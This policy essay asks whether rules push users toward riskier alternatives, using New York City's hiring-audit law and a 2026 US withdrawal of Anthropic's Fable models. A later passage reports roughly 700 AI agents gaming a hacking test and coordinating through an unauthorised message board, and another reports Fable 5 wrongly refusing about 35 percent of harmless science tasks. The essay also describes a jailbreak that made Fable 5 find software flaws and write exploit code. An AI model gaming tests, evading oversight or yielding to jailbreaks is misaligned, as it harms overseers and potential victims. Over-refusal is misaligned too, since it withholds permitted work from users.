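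There is good reason to doubt that people hire fairly. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing a long history of discrimination in hiring that continues today. It also cites evidence that hiring software can discriminate by race, sex and disability, including a tool that marked down applicants whose CVs contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club".

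New York City's audit rule should help to measure bias in software. For each group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found that only nine of 386 published ratios were below 0.8.

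The published audits probably make the software look fairer than it is. Auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many, perhaps most, tools on the market would have ratios below 0.8. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Gerchick and colleagues examined 116 audits and found that missing data on applicants' race and sex could hide ratios below 0.8.

An average can hide bias even when the data are good. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes an audit of about 497,000 records from a partly automated public employment service. The results looked equal overall, but the audit found disparities by age, by salary and among people who belonged to more than one group.

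Human recruiters don't have to be audited, so the published ratios also lack a baseline. Suppose a company's recruiters had an impact ratio of 0.6 for women before it bought a tool with a ratio of 0.75. The published audit would make the tool look discriminatory, even though dropping it would make hiring less fair.

### How New York employers responded

A few months after the city began to enforce the rule, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. They found audits from only 18. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law or give up their software, since some may never have used such tools and each employer decides for itself whether the rule applies.

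The researchers also contacted the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the rule didn't apply to them, and two supplied an audit. The remaining company said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York because of the rule. Its reply is direct evidence that the rule displaced automated tools, but only three companies acknowledged being covered, far too few to estimate how common this response was.

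Lawyer Michael Schulman told Columbia News Service (*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, 2024) that he had heard of other employers giving up AI because of the city's law. Some of his clients worried that they would reach fewer diverse candidates without AI. In fields such as investment banking, recruiters have often relied on word of mouth and alumni associations, which can exclude outsiders. If employers went back to those methods, hiring may well have become less fair. But this is a lawyer's account of his clients' fears, and nobody compared whom they hired before and after.

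More employers seem to have avoided the rule than stopped using the software. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, while an industry report found that over 98 percent of those companies used software to manage applications. The rule may never have covered much of that software, but some employers may have relied on its exemption for scores that don't outweigh other factors. Their applicants would still face much the same software.

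Weak enforcement made New York City's AI hiring law easy to avoid. The New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city had found one. A strictly enforced rule might lead more employers to drop their tools, so New York's experience is a poor guide to the effects of the European Union's much heavier duties.

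New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) has since ordered a study of how these tools affect employees. To measure displacement, the study would also have to find the employers that gave up their tools and examine how they choose people now.

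## Do rules for the newest AI models leave people with riskier ones?

On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted the AI company Anthropic's two newest models, and the company withdrew them worldwide until 1 July. Its older models stayed available. The episode is a rare chance to see whether a strict rule on new AI leads people to use something riskier. But it lasted less than three weeks, and a Chinese competitor released a popular model during that time.

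### How voluntary testing became a kind of licensing

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs officials to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose. The order states that this section does not authorise mandatory licensing. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* interprets that clause as ruling out an "FDA for AI", but notes that the order creates the benchmark a mandatory system would need.

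For Anthropic's models, the government used export law instead. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use its Fable and Mythos models. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it blocked everyone. S&P Global (2026) reports that the official responsible for export controls later told Congress that the decision had not gone through interagency review and did not need to.

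OpenAI then held back its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. It gave a small group of partners access on 26 June, and the government allowed a broad launch about twelve days later. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the threat of export controls has made the scheme voluntary "in name only". The Cato Institute (2026), which usually disagrees with the Center on regulation, calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". The government reportedly finished the detailed framework in August but has not published it.

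Congress could replace this arrangement with a statute such as the FRONTIER Act, which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The bill had not become law by early December 2026. The Center for American Progress wants any such power to be temporary, to cover open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), and to come with public disclosure and court review. A power that covered models already in use would create much less new-source bias than one that applied only at release.

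The executive order exempts models that are less capable of hacking, whatever their age, and most old models qualify. New Source Review exempted old boilers even though they were dirtier, whereas a threshold based on capability is at least meant to exempt the less dangerous models.

### What users did in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, three days before the order. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that Fable 5 received 22 requests in its first four days for every 100 that went to Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous leading model. The data come from a service that passes requests from companies' software to AI models. When Fable 5 became unavailable, its users had only just started to rely on it, and most could easily return to Opus 4.8. No published figures track those users individually.

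*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an unsigned blog post, looked for displacement on OpenRouter, a platform where developers can switch between hundreds of models. It measured traffic in tokens, the pieces of text that models process. Anthropic's token counts below are its share multiplied by the total.

| OpenRouter in June 2026 | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
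| All traffic (trillion tokens) | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |
| Anthropic's share | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Anthropic's traffic (trillion tokens) | 4.6 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek's share | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |

The post concludes that GLM, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai, took most of the market share that Anthropic lost. But half of that loss only reversed Anthropic's gain in the week it released Fable 5, and Anthropic's traffic was more than a fifth higher at the end of the month than at the beginning. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, lost more market share than Anthropic did, although no government had withdrawn its models.

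The daily figures are more informative. Before the order, developers sent GLM about 63 billion tokens a day. On the three days after it, they sent between 36 billion and 50 billion. Traffic jumped to 262 billion on 16 June and 600 billion on 17 June, when Z.ai announced and then published the weights of GLM-5.2. Two of the three low days fell on a weekend, but traffic was also low on the Monday. The new model therefore explains the rise better than the withdrawal does. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* dates the start of the rollout to 13 June, so nobody can completely separate the two causes. Z.ai may also have gained customers because Fable 5 was unavailable when they were looking for a new model.

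Business spending data do not show customers leaving Anthropic either. *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, from the spending management company Ramp, reports that the share of American businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points in June, to 42.4 percent. Among firms using platforms that offer open-weight and Chinese models, 93.2 percent also paid Anthropic. Customer counts can miss firms that keep their subscriptions but move much of their work elsewhere, and some of that probably happened. A newspaper article, *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*, reports that the limits on Fable slowed the company's revenue growth in June, but that growth then recovered.

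Fable 5 was less popular than its reputation suggested. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that in the month after the model returned, it made up 6 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 percent of their spending on Anthropic's models. Fable 5 cost about twice as much per token as OpenAI's best model. Most businesses would therefore have used something older or cheaper even if the government had done nothing. Regulation may be partly responsible for the low share, because Ramp's economist told the newspaper that the government's data retention rules had put customers off.

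Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the government may have acted out of hostility to Anthropic, after a dispute over military use of its models. If so, the timing of the withdrawal had little to do with demand for the model, which makes the before-and-after comparison a cleaner natural experiment. The comparison's greater weakness is that all these figures measure usage and spending, not cyberattacks, bad advice or any other harm. They therefore help estimate *d* in the earlier formula but not *b* − *a*.

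### Was the withdrawn model more dangerous than the ones left?

The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Every model the company tested on the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

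If that is right, an attacker who wanted to use this technique lost almost nothing when Fable 5 became unavailable. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre agreed that the model's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The department's letter gave no details of the danger it saw, so outsiders have only Anthropic's evidence.

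The withdrawal also affected people who defend computer systems. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic had given it only to a small number of trusted organisations that use it to find and repair flaws. Some American organisations got it back on 26 June, and others waited longer. During that time, attackers could still use every other model on the market.

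The government might still have been right to worry about what people would find later. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, but that somebody probably would one day. Anyone who did would have something close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A recall after that discovery would come too late for anyone already attacked.

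### Better safeguards and greater capability

A new AI model, unlike a new boiler, can be more dangerous than its predecessor even if it refuses more harmful requests, because its failures do more damage.

Suppose criminals send 1,000 harmful requests to each of two models. The old model helps with 50 of them, and each request it helps with leads to one unit of damage, for a total of 50. The new model helps with only 10, but each leads to ten units of damage, for a total of 100. The new model therefore helps with a fifth as many requests but causes twice as much damage. It would be the safer model if each request it helped with led to less than five units of damage. A full count would also include mistakes in ordinary use, where the new model may do better, and the attacks that defenders prevent with its help.

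A model's age is a poor guide to *a*. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on the same day and have the same underlying abilities, yet one is far easier to misuse than the other. A regulator needs to know how capable a model is, what safeguards it has, and who can use it.

The newest models can also do harm that nobody asked for. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026), a newsletter, summarises an independent review of an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack involved OpenAI models, and about 700 AI agents took part over seven days. The agents were trying to game a test of their hacking ability. They and several hundred others exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a message board that nobody had authorised. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Since the agents were taking a test, a rule about public release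 might not have prevented the attack, and keeping a model off the market does not prevent harm from its use inside the company that developed it.

Fable 5's own safeguards cause displacement on a small scale, because the system passes the requests they block to the older Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on one test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35 percent and switched to the older model partway through because science questions were misclassified as cybersecurity or biology. Sending a dangerous request to a weaker model reduces risk, but a user whose harmless request is blocked gets a worse answer and has a reason to try another company's model. The safeguard Anthropic added before Fable 5 returned blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more ordinary coding requests.

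The analogy with power plants is weakest on how long the old technology stays in use. Stavins expected the worst effects where equipment lasts for decades, but software developers abandon AI models within weeks. Vercel found that GLM-5.2 took 76 percent of its model family's June traffic in about two weeks. Users moved quickly that month when a better model was available at an acceptable price. A short delay to a new closed model therefore keeps its predecessor in use for about as long as the delay lasts. The company that made the old model can also retire it at any time, though nobody can retire an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

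### Displacement to open-weight and foreign models

Critics of American limits worry more that people will use Chinese models than that they will use older American ones. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, warned in June that the restrictions could help Chinese companies beat American ones in foreign sales. Analysts interviewed in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) expected the same. One, Paul Triolo, thought companies and governments would consider non-American models until they knew what criteria the American government was applying.

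This was a prediction, and the shift had begun before the order. Gordon notes that the four most-used models on OpenRouter were already Chinese the week before. By mid-July, Chinese models handled 58 percent of the tokens that American firms sent through the platform, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). The commentary attributes this share to the models' price and performance. In June, DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, while Fable 5 cost $50.

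OpenRouter also gives an exaggerated picture of the market. Vercel found that open-weight models handled 29 percent of tokens on its own service in June, up from 11 percent in April, but accounted for less than 4 percent of spending. Much of that work was high-volume and low-risk, and customers kept using American models where mistakes were expensive. Some cheap models also need more tokens to do the same job. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that GLM-5.2 uses about 42,000 tokens a task, compared with 16,000 for GPT-5.5. Only 5.8 percent of the AI-buying businesses in Ramp's data used platforms like these.

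Two legal software companies illustrate why firms switch to Chinese models. Thomson Reuters moved document-review work from Anthropic's Claude to a model it had adapted from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, and Nolan reports that it was looking for useful results at lower cost. Harvey built its new model on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Nolan reports that the new model beat Fable 5 on complex legal tasks. Nolan does not cite regulation as a reason in either case. A government that wants fewer firms to use Chinese models may need to worry more about price than about a month of testing.

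For misuse, however, even a small amount of displacement could matter. An attacker needs only one capable model, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can weaken its safeguards. The risk depends on how soon open-weight models gain the abilities that a government is trying to restrict. In the spring of 2026, DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind the best models. In August, Ramp estimated that open-source models were only a few months behind. Nolan reported that Z.ai was close to releasing a larger model that many people expected to match the best American ones at hacking.

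With a gap of three to six months, a 30-day review uses a sixth to a third of the lead. The executive order also creates a clearinghouse where government and industry can find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The review time could be well spent if hospitals and banks use it to repair their systems, because they will then be better protected when an open-weight model with the same abilities appears. But if a review took longer than the gap, attackers could have those abilities before most defenders did, and the best model available to the public would be one without dependable safeguards.

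The gap might also widen if American companies released their models later. Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese developers of training on the output of American models. To the extent that they do, a delay in the United States would also slow Chinese developers, because they can't copy a model they can't use. Displacement would then be smaller than the present gap suggests. Nobody has measured how much of Chinese developers' progress depends on copying.

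### When the old option carries no comparable danger

The displacement argument weakens if only the newest models could cause a catastrophe. Suppose a future model might help someone start a pandemic or might escape human control, and today's models are too weak to do either. For that danger, *b* is close to zero. When a rule sends a user back to an older model, the switch then reduces this risk or leaves it unchanged, even if the older model is worse at everything else.

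Broughel accepts part of this in *Rules for Robots*. He is an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually opposes regulation. He complains that governments make AI rules before they understand the problem, but he writes that longer-term existential risks will probably need "special and potentially more aggressive solutions" than everyday ones. He would prioritise them once someone has shown that the danger is large enough, and he criticises AI licensing proposals because their supporters rarely explain how licensing would reduce that danger.

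Delay does harm here too if advanced AI would reduce other dangers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that releasing a new generation of models carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people, which is 100,000 expected deaths. Suppose the same models would prevent 30,000 deaths a year through better medicine. A six-month delay would then result in 15,000 deaths that the models would have prevented, so it reduces total expected deaths only if the extra time cuts the chance of disaster by more than 15 percent.

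Much of the disagreement about pausing AI is about that last figure. People who expect testing and research to make the models much safer in six months should favour the delay, while those who expect developers to learn little until they release the models should oppose it, even if both groups agree about the size of the danger. A delay in one country could also increase the chance of disaster if a less careful developer elsewhere builds the first such model.

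The calculation changes if the disaster could end humanity. Some people would then count everyone who might have lived in later centuries, so even a tiny reduction in the risk can justify a very long delay in their view. Others count mainly people alive now, many of whom would die of diseases during the wait. Better evidence about AI would not settle this moral disagreement. Existing dangers could also threaten humanity, and if AI would help control them, even people who give great weight to future generations would have a reason not to wait too long.

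### Should governments approve models before release?

Stoica (2026), in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, argues against relying on approval in advance. He is a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-founded Databricks and other technology companies, so he has a commercial stake in the rules. He argues that a regulator would have to foresee every task, tool and setting in which people might use a model, including tools that don't exist yet. He would treat tests before release as a baseline and put most of the effort into watching what systems do in use, with independent assessors and investigations of incidents. Companies that monitored their systems, reported problems and fixed them quickly would get some legal protection. He also warns that if rules slow American companies while other countries advance, leadership will move abroad and AI will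 be no safer worldwide.

The discovery of the Amazon technique supports him. Anthropic says that its own staff, the American and British governments and outside testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before release, yet the government learned of the technique only afterwards. Unlike approval at release, continuous assessment would also cover old models, so it would give them no advantage over new ones.

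Stoica's comparison of models with people supports approval before release more than he acknowledges. People aren't imprisoned for being capable of a crime, but they must pass tests before flying passengers or performing surgery, as Stoica himself mentions. A company can also run thousands of copies of a model at once. And his approach depends on being able to correct mistakes after release. Anthropic added a safeguard to Fable 5 within three weeks of the order, but no developer can do that for open-weight copies already on other people's computers. A check before release is therefore the last chance to stop a serious danger from an open-weight model.

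Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, even though it was the first company to lose a model in this way. It wants a transparent process based on technical facts, and it argues that withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. That standard would clearly be new-source bias, because older models have jailbreaks too and would stay on sale. But large developers can afford a long approval process more easily than small ones, so Anthropic's support for such a process is weaker evidence in its favour than a newcomer's support would be.

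The company has proposed a way of scoring jailbreaks that would help with this problem. One of its four measures is in effect a jailbreak's marginal risk, counting weaker AI models among the existing tools. The others are how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily people can find it. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon technique is right, the technique would score close to zero on marginal risk, and a government using that measure would have had little reason to act.

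Unpredictable rules probably push more users to other models than a short, known delay does. A company that knows it must wait 30 days for a new model can plan for the date and use the old one until then, but a company whose supplier might suddenly lose a model, as Anthropic did at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, has a reason to keep an open-weight model in reserve permanently. A government could reduce that incentive by publishing its criteria and a deadline for each decision, and by applying the same danger test to models already in use.
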